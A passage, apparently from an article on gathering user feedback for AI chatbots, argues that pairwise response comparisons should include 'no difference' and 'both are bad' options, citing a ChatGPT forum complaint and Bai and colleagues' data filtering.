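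The study covered ratings and comments, not choices between responses, but much of it applies to choices too. A comparison should make clear what the user is judging, show the privacy notice before the click, and let the user decline to pick a response. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains of having to pick between two nearly identical answers, or between two wrong ones. A forced pick between near-copies adds only noise, and Bai and colleagues left out choices for which the rater had given the weakest level of preference. Buttons for "no difference" and "both are bad" would let users report these cases directly, including that both responses are bad, which no choice between the two can record.
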